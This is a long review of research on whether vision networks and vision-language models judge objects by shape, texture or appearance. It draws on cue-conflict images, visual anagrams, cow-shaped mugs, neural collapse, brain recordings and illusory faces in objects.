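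These results are weaker evidence against a texture bias than they appear, because the researchers did not weaken the two cues equally. By their own measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle just because the shuffle removed more. Shuffling also adds artificial edges where the squares meet. When the researchers drew only those edges over intact pictures, using an 8-by-8 grid, the basic ResNet-50's score fell to 0.54, compared with 0.07 for the full shuffle. The edges therefore explain only part of the drop.

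Comparisons between networks are safer, since every network received the same altered pictures. The difference between 0.28 and 0.62 is good evidence that training affects how well a CNN performs without local shape.

The disagreement matters more for the theory of CNNs than for predicting how one will label a dog-shaped cloud. A small square from the cloud's edge contains a soft white billow, which looks like cloud whether we call it texture or local shape. So on both accounts, a CNN with ordinary ImageNet training should lean towards "cloud".

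### When only the arrangement differs

Overall shape can be tested directly with two pictures that contain the same small pieces in different places. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made such pairs in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. The pictures in each pair use the same 16 square tiles, arranged to form a different animal in each, such as a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

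The tiles came from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step. Each time, the program computes what to remove to make the picture more like a wolf. It also rearranges the tiles, computes what to remove to make the new arrangement more like an elephant, and puts that result back in the original tile order. It then combines the two results and removes the combined noise from the picture. After many steps, the same tiles show a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

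The researchers tested 86 networks on 72 pairs of pictures drawn from nine animals. A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it labels both pictures correctly. A network that detects which tiles are present but not where they are must give both pictures the same label, so it scores zero. Random guessing would get 1 pair in 81 right, or about 1.2%.

Networks with similar ImageNet accuracy got very different scores. A vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and processes each one using information from all the others, scored 23.6% after ordinary training on labelled pictures. A similar transformer from SigLIP, a model trained, like CLIP, on images and text, scored 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were 76.4% and 75.0%, respectively. ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and none of the three BagNets scored more than 5.5%. The best networks approached the human score.

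Training on text may not explain the whole gap. The anagrams are painted in black on a grey background, and a model trained on captioned internet pictures has probably seen more paintings than one trained on ImageNet photographs. SigLIP also chose its labels by comparing the picture with captions, while the other transformer used its ImageNet labels. DINOv2, a family of transformers trained on images without text or labels, also did well, with one mid-sized version scoring 61.1%.

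An experiment on that DINOv2 network supports the idea that the score depends on relations between distant parts. Doshi and colleagues restricted each patch to information from patches at most one or two steps away, in one layer at a time. The score dropped sharply when they did this in the middle layers. It hardly changed when they instead blocked only the nearby patches.

The anagrams also show that shape bias can be misleading. Networks trained on stylized pictures had a much higher shape bias than ordinary ones but little or no advantage on the anagrams. Across all 86 networks the two measures correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Removing the background texture from cue-conflict images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks by about as much as stylized training did, even though the networks had not changed. This supports Burgert and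 colleagues' complaint that the background gives texture an unfair advantage.

Hidden-shape pictures resemble the dog-shaped cloud more closely than anagrams do. An image generator paints an ordinary scene so that its large areas of light and dark form something else, such as a cat. As with the cloud, only the large-scale arrangement depicts the hidden shape, while the details belong to the scene. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) describes two collections of these pictures used to test models. IllusoryVQA hides digits, animals and other things in natural scenes, and HC-Bench hides objects and words in Latin or Chinese script.

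The wording of the question can affect a model's answer, as it does a person's. "What is hidden here?" reveals that there is something to find, while "What is this a picture of?" can be answered with either the scene or the cat. A model could do well on the first question and never mention the cat in answer to the second.

The anagram test has a similar limitation. Like ImageNet-R, it treats "wolf" as the correct label for a painted wolf and doesn't include "painting" as an alternative. A high score therefore shows that a network can recognise a wolf from the arrangement of its parts, but not that it would distinguish the painting from the animal.

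### Asking for shape or texture

Users can ask a chatbot that accepts pictures to label an image by a particular cue. These models usually combine a vision encoder, which turns the picture into embeddings, with a large language model, which writes the answer. Gavrikov and colleagues gave the cue-conflict images to many such models, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, and asked which of the 16 categories best described each image.

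Shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%. When the researchers asked for a short description instead, the average was slightly higher, at 63.9% compared with 61.6% for the multiple-choice question. These values are far above the 22% of ResNet-50 but well below the human 96%. CLIP's vision encoder, which many of the chatbots use, scored about 60% without a chatbot attached, so much of the difference from ResNet-50 was already present in the encoder. (The only models known to reach human levels at the time were classifiers built on image generators.)

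The researchers then changed the prompt, for example by telling the model to identify the main shape in the image. They also had a language model write new prompts, score them and try to improve them. Changing the prompt alone could lower shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72% without much change in accuracy. Steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape.

People also had trouble switching cues, though their bias was toward shape. When Geirhos and colleagues told a new group to ignore the shapes and click on the texture category, the bias remained substantial. The participants saw each image only briefly and had a second and a half to answer, so they might have done better with more time.

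If a user asked a chatbot about the same image twice, once about shape and once about texture, it would probably give the same label both times for most images, because a range of 49% to 72% is narrow. Gavrikov and colleagues report that the vision encoders' embeddings contained both cues and that the language model tended to suppress one of them. If this is right, these chatbots have the information for both answers but lose one of the cues late in the process. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current chatbots may respond to such prompts quite differently.

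Text used only in training can also affect which cues a network uses. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a test of vision encoders on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Standard encoders mostly followed texture, while those trained with language guidance relied much less on texture and much more on shape.

### The cloud and the shoe

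These experiments suggest which label each cue would favour for the dog-shaped cloud and for the long patterned shoe lying in the grass, although none of them used clouds or snake-like shoes. The table lists these labels.

| Cue | Dog-shaped cloud | Snake-like shoe |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Dog | Snake |
| Texture | Cloud | Snake |
| Parts | Dog | Shoe |
| Arrangement of parts | Dog | Shoe |
| Surroundings | Cloud | Snake |

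A network that depends on small-scale detail should label the cloud "cloud", and the sky around it should make that label more likely. Baker and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhu, Xie and Yuille in which networks did better than chance at naming an object from the background alone, after the researchers had removed the object from the picture. A network with a high configural shape score is more likely to recognize the dog. It is also likely to rely less on the sky, because in tests by Doshi and colleagues this score correlated at 0.76 with a preference for the object over its background, compared with only 0.32 for shape bias.

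The shoe is a harder case because its outline, its pattern and the grass all favour "snake", and only details such as the laces, sole and foot opening show that it is a shoe. Texture may be especially misleading. In tests by Burgert and colleagues, ResNet-50 relied unusually heavily on texture for some ImageNet categories, including the sidewinder, a rattlesnake with a blotched back. A network with a higher shape bias would rely less on the pattern, but it could produce either label, depending on whether it used the long outline or the laces and sole.

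A higher shape bias makes "dog" more likely for the cloud, makes "shoe" more likely for an ordinary shoe with a snakeskin print, and has no clear effect on the long shoe in the grass. The network still returns one label in each case. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of shape and texture evidence, and the cloud supplies 4 units of shape evidence for "dog" and 4 units of texture evidence for "cloud". With a weight of 0.5 for shape and 1 for texture, the logits are 2 for "dog" and 4 for "cloud", and softmax gives "dog" a share of 0.12. Swapping the weights gives the network a higher shape bias and raises the share for "dog" to 0.88, but neither output shows that the picture contains strong evidence for both labels.

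To report both what an object looks like and what it is, the network would have to weigh the same cues in two ways, much as Thibaut and Dupont's students sorted the invented shapes by their legs but judged similarity by their tops. Separate outputs for shape and texture would be enough for the cloud, because its shape makes it resemble something else and its texture shows that it is a cloud. They would not be enough for the shoe, because its texture helps make it look like a snake, and the parts that identify it as a shoe are recognized by their shape.

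## Where appearance and category appear in a network's layers

A network's label shows only which cues counted most in its final decision. The layers before the output head may still represent both what an object looks like and what it is. Researchers have looked for both kinds of information in these layers, mostly with representational similarity analysis. Their findings depend heavily on which pictures they used to separate appearance from category.

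### A cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug

Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, put together nine sets of three pictures. Each set has an animal, an ordinary object and a version of the object made to look like the animal, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The lookalike has the same use and size as the ordinary object, but it has animal features such as eyes, a mouth or limbs.

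The researchers compared two hypotheses. Under the animacy hypothesis, the nine lookalikes belong with the nine ordinary objects, because none of them is a living animal. Under the appearance hypothesis, the lookalikes belong with the animals. The 27 pictures form 351 pairs. The hypotheses make the same prediction for 189 pairs and opposite predictions for the other 162, each of which pairs a lookalike with an animal or an ordinary object. The agreements and disagreements almost cancel out, so the hypotheses correlate at only 0.07.

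To find out which hypothesis fitted people's judgments, Bracci and colleagues asked volunteers to arrange the pictures on a screen by similarity, without saying what kind of similarity to use. They also gave the pictures to VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, which had been trained on ImageNet labels, about 40% of which are animals. They took the 1,000 logits each network computed for each picture and treated two pictures as similar if their logits were correlated. The table shows how well each hypothesis correlated with the results.

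| | Appearance | Animacy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| VGG-19 | −0.04 | 0.73 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.01 | 0.55 |

People judged similarity by both appearance and animacy but gave more weight to animacy. The networks' logits reflected only animacy, so they grouped the cow mug with the mugs and kettles.

Animacy is a crude stand-in for category membership, so a high score does not show that a network recognised the cow mug as a mug. A network can get a high score by giving manufactured objects similar logits, even if it has no information about what is alive. A cow mug has the glazed surface of a mug, and Bracci and colleagues list shape and texture among the properties that cow mugs and ordinary mugs share. Networks that rely on texture or local shape, as these probably do, could therefore group the two.

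### A small peak before the output

Bracci and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer. Animacy fitted better than appearance throughout both networks. The appearance correlation stayed below the baseline in most layers. Near the end it rose to a peak of 0.20 in VGG-19 and 0.19 in GoogLeNet, then fell to about zero in the final stages.

This pattern would make sense if the networks assembled large features, such as a face or a set of legs, only in their later layers, and then gave those features little weight when they did not help predict the label. For example, eyes are good evidence for "cow" in ordinary photographs but do not help identify a mug.

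The peak is too small to support much of a theory. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the distances, and a network that followed the animacy hypothesis perfectly would still score 0.07 on appearance. The 351 pairs are also not independent. Each picture appears in 26 of them, so one unusual picture, such as an odd cow mug, could affect all 26. Both networks showed the same rise and fall, which makes a chance result less likely, but they were trained on the same photographs.

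Despite the zero at the output, the logits still contained information about which animal each lookalike resembled. Bracci and colleagues found that, in both networks, each lookalike's logits were closer to those of its own animal than to those of the other eight. The cow mug's logits, for example, were more like the cow's than the duck's. They were also closer to the plain mug's than to those of other objects, and the overall pattern of the lookalikes' logits was that of a manufactured object.

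Both results can be true because the appearance hypothesis is broad. It predicts that the cow mug will be as close to a duck as to a cow, and only 9 of the 81 pairs of a lookalike and an animal match a lookalike with its own animal. A network that followed the animacy hypothesis perfectly, except that it represented every lookalike as identical to its own animal, would have a correlation of just 0.12 with the appearance hypothesis. The analysis is therefore barely sensitive to the most obvious kind of resemblance, that of a cow mug to a cow.

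### Separating category from shape

Two studies by overlapping teams used other pictures to compare category with object shape. In *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) used 54 photographs from six categories: animals, minerals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports equipment and tools. Each object was close in shape to an object from another category. People judged how similar the objects were in shape and, separately, in category.

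The final layers of three networks correlated with the shape judgments at between 0.3 and 0.4, close to the highest value possible given how much people disagreed with each other. They correlated less strongly with category, but still more strongly than simpler vision programs did. GoogLeNet's output separated natural objects from manufactured ones almost perfectly, although only 23 of the 54 objects were on its list of labels. The labels also contained no information that a guitar and a flute are both instruments. Kubilius and colleagues speculate that the network learned such links because related objects often appear in the same training photographs.

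The networks distinguished categories about as well when they received only silhouettes of the objects. Their category information must therefore have come largely from outlines, even though the collection was designed to separate category from shape. This is probably because objects with the same general shape can still differ in the details of their contours, and some of these details are typical of a category.

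*Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zeman, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) uses the same 54 photographs and adds a set of 32. Half of the new pictures show animals and half show other things, and each half contains both long, thin shapes and compact ones. The long shapes include a slug and a wooden spoon, and the compact ones include a guinea pig and a squash. The table gives the correlations at the last layer before softmax. CaffeNet is a version of AlexNet.

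| Network | Shape, 32 pictures | Category, 32 pictures | Shape, 54 pictures | Category, 54 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| VGG-19 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

(For category in the 32 pictures, the paper's text gives a range that starts at 0.34, which doesn't fit the 0.22 in its own table.)

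In all four networks, shape was usually detectable from the first layer. Category detection stayed near chance until the last few layers and was highest at the end. Shape became less detectable in the final layers but didn't disappear.

Zeman and colleagues took the results of three networks on the 54 photographs from the earlier study. Kubilius and colleagues had described the category correlation as much weaker than the shape correlation, but in this table it is slightly stronger for two of the three networks. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so I would rely only on their shared finding that both kinds of information reach the last layer.

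All three studies found that category was strongest at or near the output, and that appearance declined there. Shape kept a correlation of roughly 0.3 or more, while animal appearance fell to zero. The simplest explanation for this difference is that the studies measured different kinds of appearance. A cow mug and a duck-shaped kettle both look like animals, but their outlines have little in common, so a layer could represent outlines well without grouping the two. A network may also need outlines to recognise almost any object, whereas none of its labels corresponds to looking like an animal in general.

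The results also differ in the early layers, where Bracci and colleagues found animacy already ahead of appearance, while Zeman and colleagues found almost no category information, even when the categories were animal and non-animal. Zeman and colleagues had balanced shapes across the two groups, but in the cow-mug pictures, lookalikes tend to share a shape with ordinary objects. Even a comparison of raw pixels matched each lookalike to its own object better than to others. So the early lead for animacy may have had little to do with category.

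It is also unclear whether these networks represent shape as people do. In *An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity*, ShapeComp, a program designed to measure shape, predicted people's similarity judgments of unfamiliar, computer-generated shapes better than object-recognition networks did.

### Why appearance might fade at the end

Training on category labels may itself remove appearance from the last layers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven image collections and kept going after the networks classified nearly all their training pictures correctly. For ImageNet, they counted this final phase as starting at 99.6% accuracy on the training pictures. As it went on, four things happened together:

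- The embeddings of all training pictures with the same label moved towards a single point, their average.
- These averages became equally long, when measured from the centre of all of them, and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- The output head's weights for each label came to point in the same direction as that label's average.
- The network's decision became a matter of choosing the label with the nearest average.

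Papyan and colleagues named this neural collapse. With C labels, the cosine between any two averages approaches −1/(C − 1). For the four labels "cloud", "dog", "shoe" and "snake", that is −1/3, and the averages sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

Complete collapse would erase resemblance from the output. Suppose the dog-shaped cloud was a training picture, so its embedding lies exactly on the "cloud" average, and its logit for "cloud" is 3. The weights for the other three labels all lie at the same angle to the embedding, so their logits are all −1. Softmax then gives "cloud" 0.95 and each of the others 0.017. Because "dog" and "shoe" get the same score, the output no longer contains the small differences between wrong labels that Hinton and colleagues used to train their smaller networks.

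Collapse may explain part of the drop that Bracci and colleagues found, but not all of it. Collapse puts every label equally far from every other, so a cow would be as far from a duck as from a kettle. If VGG-19 had collapsed completely, its distances would have correlated with the animacy hypothesis at only about 0.15. This assumes that each animal and each ordinary object has its own label, and that each lookalike sits at the same point as the ordinary object of its kind. The actual correlation was 0.73, so whatever removed the appearance signal left the broad division between animals and objects in place.

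Collapse also happens mainly to pictures the network has trained on. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that the embeddings of training pictures often collapsed, while those of test pictures did not. The cow mugs were new to the networks, so there was no particular reason to expect their embeddings to land on an average.

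These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the idea. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out that collapse is gradual and starts before the final phase of training. Its extent depends on factors such as the loss and the size of the network, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). Ordinary training also lowers any noticeable score for "cow" on a picture labelled "mug", so the network may lose some of its sensitivity to animal features on mugs long before any collapse.

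A network that seems to have collapsed can still keep distinctions that were absent from its training labels. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten categories of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship", and trained a network on the five combined labels. Early in training, the embeddings formed ten groups that matched the original categories. Later they gathered into five, as expected under collapse. But each of the five still contained two smaller groups, one for each original category, and these remained after 1,000 passes through the training pictures.

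The researchers then tried to recover the ten categories without using the original labels. They reduced each of the five groups to two dimensions, automatically split it into two clusters, and used the clusters as labels to train a linear probe on the embeddings. The probe classified test pictures into the original ten categories with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network of the same design trained on all ten labels.

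By analogy, a network that learned to label both cow mugs and plain mugs "mug" could still represent them separately, but the analogy is loose. Airplanes and dogs look very different, and each made up half of the pictures with their shared label. Cow mugs differ from other mugs in only a few features and are probably rare in any training set, so a network is much less likely to form a separate group for them.

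### Information that the distances miss

Similarity analysis can miss information that a probe would easily find. Kubilius and colleagues distinguish information that dominates a representation from information that is available in it, meaning that a simple classifier could learn to extract it. In their example, people sort nine invented shapes into spiky, smooth and cube-like groups. A classifier could learn this sorting from the features that a very simple vision program computes. But the distances between those features don't match the similarities people see, because other differences between the shapes affect the distances more.

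The same could be true of the cow mugs. Suppose a layer has 102 units, of which 100 are on only for real animals and the other two are on for anything that looks like an animal. A probe could read either of those two units and identify every lookalike without a mistake. But if distance is the number of units on which two pictures differ, the cow mug is 100 away from the cow and only 2 away from the plain mug. Over the 27 pictures, this layer would correlate with the appearance hypothesis at only 0.09, so a similarity analysis would detect almost no effect of appearance. A result near zero, like that of VGG-19, therefore doesn't show that appearance is missing from a layer.

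Even if a probe succeeded, the later layers might not use those two units. To test this, a researcher could switch them off while the network processes the cow mug and see whether the logit for any animal falls. The three similarity studies compared activations without changing them, so they can't show which information affects the label. The logits are a partial exception because they are the network's output. Anyone who receives all 1,000 of them can see that the cow mug scores more like a cow than like a duck, but a program that prints only the top label discards this information.

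The networks in these studies are also old. AlexNet dates from 2012 and ResNet-50, the newest, from 2015, and all four were trained only on ImageNet labels. The tests of visual cues found large differences between such networks and models trained on captions, so appearance may not fade in the final layers of a recent vision encoder.

### The brain puts the cow mug with the cow

Bracci and colleagues expected the networks to resemble the human visual system, because earlier studies had found many similarities. They scanned 17 people looking at the same 27 pictures, and excluded one who moved too much. They focused on the ventral occipitotemporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects. Activity there correlated more strongly with appearance than with animacy. In the back part of the region, only appearance correlated reliably with activity. In the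 front part both did, but the correlation with appearance was much stronger.

This was true even when the task required the opposite grouping. In some runs people answered "does this image depict a living animal?", where the right answer for a cow mug was no, and in others "does this image look like an animal?" The question made no detectable difference to how this region grouped the pictures. In the front part of the region, the activity pattern for the cow mug was closer to the pattern for the cow than to the patterns for other animals, but it wasn't reliably closer to the pattern for the plain mug than to the patterns for other objects.

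The networks may differ from the brain because their signals only travel forwards, while signals in the brain also travel backwards, from later areas to earlier ones. If the brain needed this feedback to find the animal in the mug, the animal grouping should take time to build up. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023) tested this with the same pictures in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*. They recorded electrical activity from 30 people, using 128 scalp sensors, and trained classifiers to identify which type of picture a person was seeing at each moment.

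The classifiers separated lookalikes from ordinary objects almost as well as they separated real animals from them. In both comparisons, accuracy first peaked a little over 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. It then fell for lookalikes but rose to a second, higher peak for real animals at about 160 milliseconds. Telling lookalikes from animals was much harder for most of the period between 80 and 272 milliseconds. Signs that the lookalikes were objects came later and were weaker. Chen and colleagues conclude that the first forward pass through the visual system already groups the cow mug with the cow, so the networks' lack of feedback doesn't explain why they fail to do so. The timing is good evidence that this grouping doesn't depend on slow feedback from distant areas, though it might not exclude quick exchanges between neighbouring ones.

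That leaves differences in training as a plausible explanation. Bracci and colleagues suggest that evolution favoured brains that were quick to detect animals, since failing to notice a lion is more dangerous than mistaking a bush for one. ImageNet training does not favour detecting animals over other objects. Changing a network's training data is one way to test this explanation, and researchers have since retrained networks on zoomorphic objects.

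When people in the scalp-recording study responded in time, they correctly said that a lookalike was not a living animal 93.4% of the time and that it looked like an animal 91.7% of the time, taking about 0.7 seconds in each case. Which question they were answering had little effect on early brain activity and only a small effect later. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the task had a much stronger effect on other areas, in the parietal and frontal cortex. This would fit a system in which people use much the same early visual response to answer both questions, and other parts of the brain select the information needed for each. However, Chen and colleagues' own recordings can't show where that selection happens.

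It is still unclear what the visual system detects when it groups the cow mug with the cow. It might respond to low-level features that animals tend to have, such as curved edges, or to something more abstract. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, looked for an effect of animacy that such features could not explain. They used visual anagrams like those of Doshi and colleagues, but rotated the whole picture instead of rearranging its tiles. One picture shows a dog when upright and a boot when rotated by 90 degrees. They used six such pairs, including an elephant and a sofa, and a duck and an airplane.

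In one experiment, people studied a target picture and then looked for it among six. They found it 108 milliseconds faster when it was the only animal or the only inanimate object than when all six were animals or all six were objects. In a memory test where one picture in a group changed, people identified the changed picture 3.7 percentage points more often when an animal had become an object or the reverse. For example, they noticed a rabbit being replaced with a boot more easily than a rabbit being replaced with a dog, even though the boot and the dog were the same picture at different angles.

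Rotation changes the direction of edges and the proportions of the outline, so Boger and Firestone repeated a version of the search task with plain blobs that kept each picture's orientation and proportions. The advantage was 76 milliseconds for the anagrams and 2 milliseconds for the blobs. The advantage also disappeared when written words such as "dog" and "boot" replaced the pictures, so thinking of the category doesn't seem to be enough to produce it. They acknowledge that their animals are all natural and their objects all manufactured, and that people might be responding to this difference instead.

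These experiments are strong evidence that human vision goes beyond low-level features, but they don't separate looking like an animal from being one. The anagram of a dog both looks like a dog and depicts one, so rotating the picture changes both properties. A search task with cow mugs could separate them. If people found a cow mug faster among plain mugs than among cows, that would show that search relies on appearance, and the opposite result would show that it relies on category.

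## What models report when an object seems to have a face

Pareidolia means seeing a familiar thing in an object or pattern that doesn't contain it, such as an animal in a cloud. Most research on it concerns faces. An electrical outlet can look like a startled face, but someone who notices this still knows it is an outlet. Illusory faces are therefore a useful test of whether models, like people, can report both what an object resembles and what it is.

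*A behavioral advantage for the face pareidolia illusion in peripheral vision* describes two competing explanations for why people see faces in objects. One is that the brain detects faces so readily that it sometimes makes mistakes. The other is that people actively interpret an ambiguous pattern as a face, which requires attention.

### A fast mistake and a fast correction

To find out which explanation fits better, Wardle, Taubert and colleagues measured how quickly the brain responds to illusory faces (*Rapid and dynamic processing of face pareidolia in the human brain*, 2020). They used 32 photographs of human faces, 32 of objects that seem to have faces, and 32 matched photographs of the same kinds of objects without faces. Twenty people rated how easily they could see a face in each photograph, from 0 to 10. The average ratings were 9.96 for human faces, 6.27 for illusory faces and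 0.70 for the matched objects.

Another 22 people looked at the pictures while sensors recorded the magnetic fields their brains produced. They only had to say whether each picture tilted left or right, so the task didn't prompt them to look for faces. The researchers then trained classifiers to use the recordings to tell the three types of picture apart, and tested them on pictures left out of the training.

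The classifiers separated illusory faces from matched objects best about 160 milliseconds after the picture appeared, when they also reached a first peak in separating human faces from objects. At that moment, the brain activity for an illusory face was closer to that for a human face than the activity for the matched object was. By about 250 milliseconds, the activity for illusory faces had become similar to that for ordinary objects.

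This early peak fits a detection mistake better than a slow reinterpretation, which should have peaked later. It doesn't show that signals travel only forwards. *Dynamic brain communication underwriting face pareidolia* (Romagnano, Kubon and colleagues, 2024) reports communication in both directions between brain regions while people see illusory faces.

The early response is also only somewhat face-like. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) reanalysed the recordings to test whether the response grouped illusory faces with human faces or with objects. The correlation with the face grouping peaked at 0.08 after 165 milliseconds, and the correlation with the object grouping peaked at 0.20 after 255 milliseconds. The object grouping fitted better from 130 milliseconds onwards.

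Wardle and colleagues point out that people still see the face long after the recordings have become object-like. Their brain scans of 16 people may help explain why. Activity in two regions that specialise in faces distinguished illusory faces from matched objects, while activity in an object region and a scene region did not. One part of the brain could therefore register the face while others register the object, but these scans are too slow to show whether both happen at once.

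### Training a detector to see faces in things

Face detectors are programs that find faces in a picture and draw boxes around them. *Seeing Faces in Things* (Hamilton, Stent and colleagues, 2024) tests whether these programs make the same mistake as people, using a collection of about 5,000 pictures called FacesInThings. The researchers used CLIP to search billions of web images for phrases such as "accidental faces", then removed pictures of real human or animal faces by hand. They drew a box around each illusory face and recorded details such as its apparent emotion and how hard it was to spot. They judged 47% of the faces to be accidental, so the collection probably also contains many objects designed to have a face, like the cow mugs.

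The researchers tested two versions of RetinaFace, a detector trained on photographs of people, before and after further training on different kinds of faces. The table shows average precision, a score from 0% to 100% that is higher when a detector finds more of the marked faces with fewer false alarms.

| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet-50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
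| Human faces | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

Hamilton and colleagues say that training on animal faces closed around half of the gap between a detector trained on human faces and one trained on illusory faces. That is right for the ResNet-50 version, which gained 11.8 of a possible 23.5 points, but the MobileNet version gained only 6.9 of 24.1, or 29%. Distorting the training pictures with effects such as blur or fog helped slightly at best.

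People may see faces in things partly because human vision evolved to detect animals as well as people. The experiment shows that a detector trained on more varied faces accepts more illusory ones, but this could be true whatever the reason for the variety. The evolutionary explanation also relies on reports of pareidolia in monkeys, and *The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* describes the evidence from other species as mixed.

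Hamilton and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of why some random patterns seem to contain faces and others don't. Suppose that a face needs four features, each in its own region, and that a random pattern produces each type of feature at an average rate of λ per region. A region matches the face if it contains exactly one feature of the right type and none of the other three. The probability that all four regions match is

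P = λ⁴ exp(−16λ)

This probability is highest when λ is 1/4, at about 1 in 14,000. Halving λ lowers it to about 1 in 30,000 because the pattern has too few features, and doubling λ lowers it to about 1 in 48,000 because too many features appear in the wrong places. The model therefore predicts that patterns of medium complexity produce the most illusory faces. People shown random noise of varying complexity did report the most faces at a medium level, and the retrained detectors also detected the most faces at that level.

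### Learning about objects as well as faces

Gupta and Dobs investigated what kind of training makes a network respond to illusory faces as people do. They compared five CNNs with the same design, VGG16, trained on different combinations of tasks, including sorting objects into categories, recognising individual people, and detecting whether a picture shows a face or an object. None of the networks had been trained on illusory faces. The researchers gave each network the 96 pictures used by Wardle and colleagues and compared its embeddings with the brain recordings.

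The three networks that had learned object categories matched the recordings best, with peak correlations of 0.13 or 0.14. The two networks that had not learned object categories peaked at only 0.07 and 0.08. Learning to recognise individual people as well as object categories did not improve the match, contrary to what Gupta and Dobs had expected.

The network trained only to recognise people barely grouped illusory faces with real ones. Its correlation with the hypothesis that the two belong together stayed at or below 0.12 in every layer, while its correlation with the hypothesis that illusory faces belong with objects reached 0.58. For the network trained only on object categories, these correlations peaked at 0.31 and 0.43 respectively. This fits the poor performance of RetinaFace, since a network trained only on human faces is unlikely to learn to respond to face-like features on a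 kettle.

In another test, Gupta and Dobs covered parts of each picture to see which ones led a network to classify it as a face. They scored each part's importance from 0 to 1. The network trained both to recognise people and to categorise objects relied heavily on the "eyes", which scored 0.72 for the face label and much lower for the object label. In the network trained only on object categories, the eyes mattered less for "face" (0.42) than for "object" (0.56). Earlier research suggests that people also rely most on the eyes, so Gupta and Dobs conclude that human-like pareidolia requires both kinds of training.

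This conclusion is too strong for the "mouth". Three of the other four networks also relied on it more for "face" than for "object". In the network trained only on object categories, the "mouth" scored 0.64 for "face" and 0.37 for "object". The case for combining the two tasks therefore depends mostly on the eyes in 32 pictures, and the comparison with the brain recordings doesn't support combining them.

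### What remains when the face is gone

A model that labels a picture of an outlet "human" might be responding to the outlet's apparent face, or it might give that answer to almost any picture. To distinguish these possibilities, Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, cropped the illusory faces out of the FacesInThings pictures and asked six models to classify each crop as human, animal, cartoon, alien or other.

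Three of the models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM) generate text. Two are versions of CLIP, which received one text for each category. The last is a vision transformer that takes no text and chooses the category whose example pictures are, on average, most similar to the image being classified.

For the main test, the researchers used 400 faces that the dataset's annotators had read as something other than human. They made three controls from each photograph:

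- A background crop from elsewhere in the photograph, away from any marked face.
- A shuffled version of the face, cut into an 8-by-8 grid of tiles and rearranged.
- A plain patch in the average colour of the face.

They also described the categories in three ways. One prompt gave only the five names. Another defined each category as a kind of face, such as "a human face" or "an animal face", and defined "other" as "none of the above". The third included a note for the text-generating models that the crop might contain a face-like pattern, and widened "human" to include human-like face patterns.

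Chen and colleagues define a model's selectivity for a control c as

Δ_c = p_r − p_c

where p_r is the percentage of illusory faces that the model calls human and p_c is the percentage of controls that it calls human under the same wording. If the answer depends on the face, Δ_c should be positive for all three controls. The table gives the percentages of "human" answers when the prompt defined the categories as kinds of face. The last column shows the results for photographs of real people.

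| Model | Illusory face | Background | Shuffled tiles | Average colour | Real face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 93.0 |
| CLIP, smaller | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 | 70.6 |
| CLIP, larger | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 | not tested |
| Vision transformer | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 | not tested |

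LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL each labeled more than half of the illusory faces human (first column), but most of LLaVA-1.5's "human" answers disappeared when the face was removed. Its selectivity was 46.8 points against the background, 34.0 against the shuffled tiles and 59.0 against the plain patch.

Qwen2-VL's selectivity was about −0.3, −7.8 and −48.8 points. The first figure is a difference of one picture in 400. The model answered "human" slightly more often for shuffled faces than for intact ones, and always for a plain patch of colour, so its 51.2% is no evidence that it responded to the faces.

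SmolVLM rarely called an illusory face human, but it almost never called a control human either, so its few "human" answers did depend on the face. A model's selectivity can't exceed the percentage of illusory faces it calls human, so SmolVLM's 4.8 points against the plain patch was the highest it could have scored. It wasn't generally reluctant to use the label, since it called 93% of real faces human. Of the six models, it came closest to the annotators' judgment that the illusory faces were not human.

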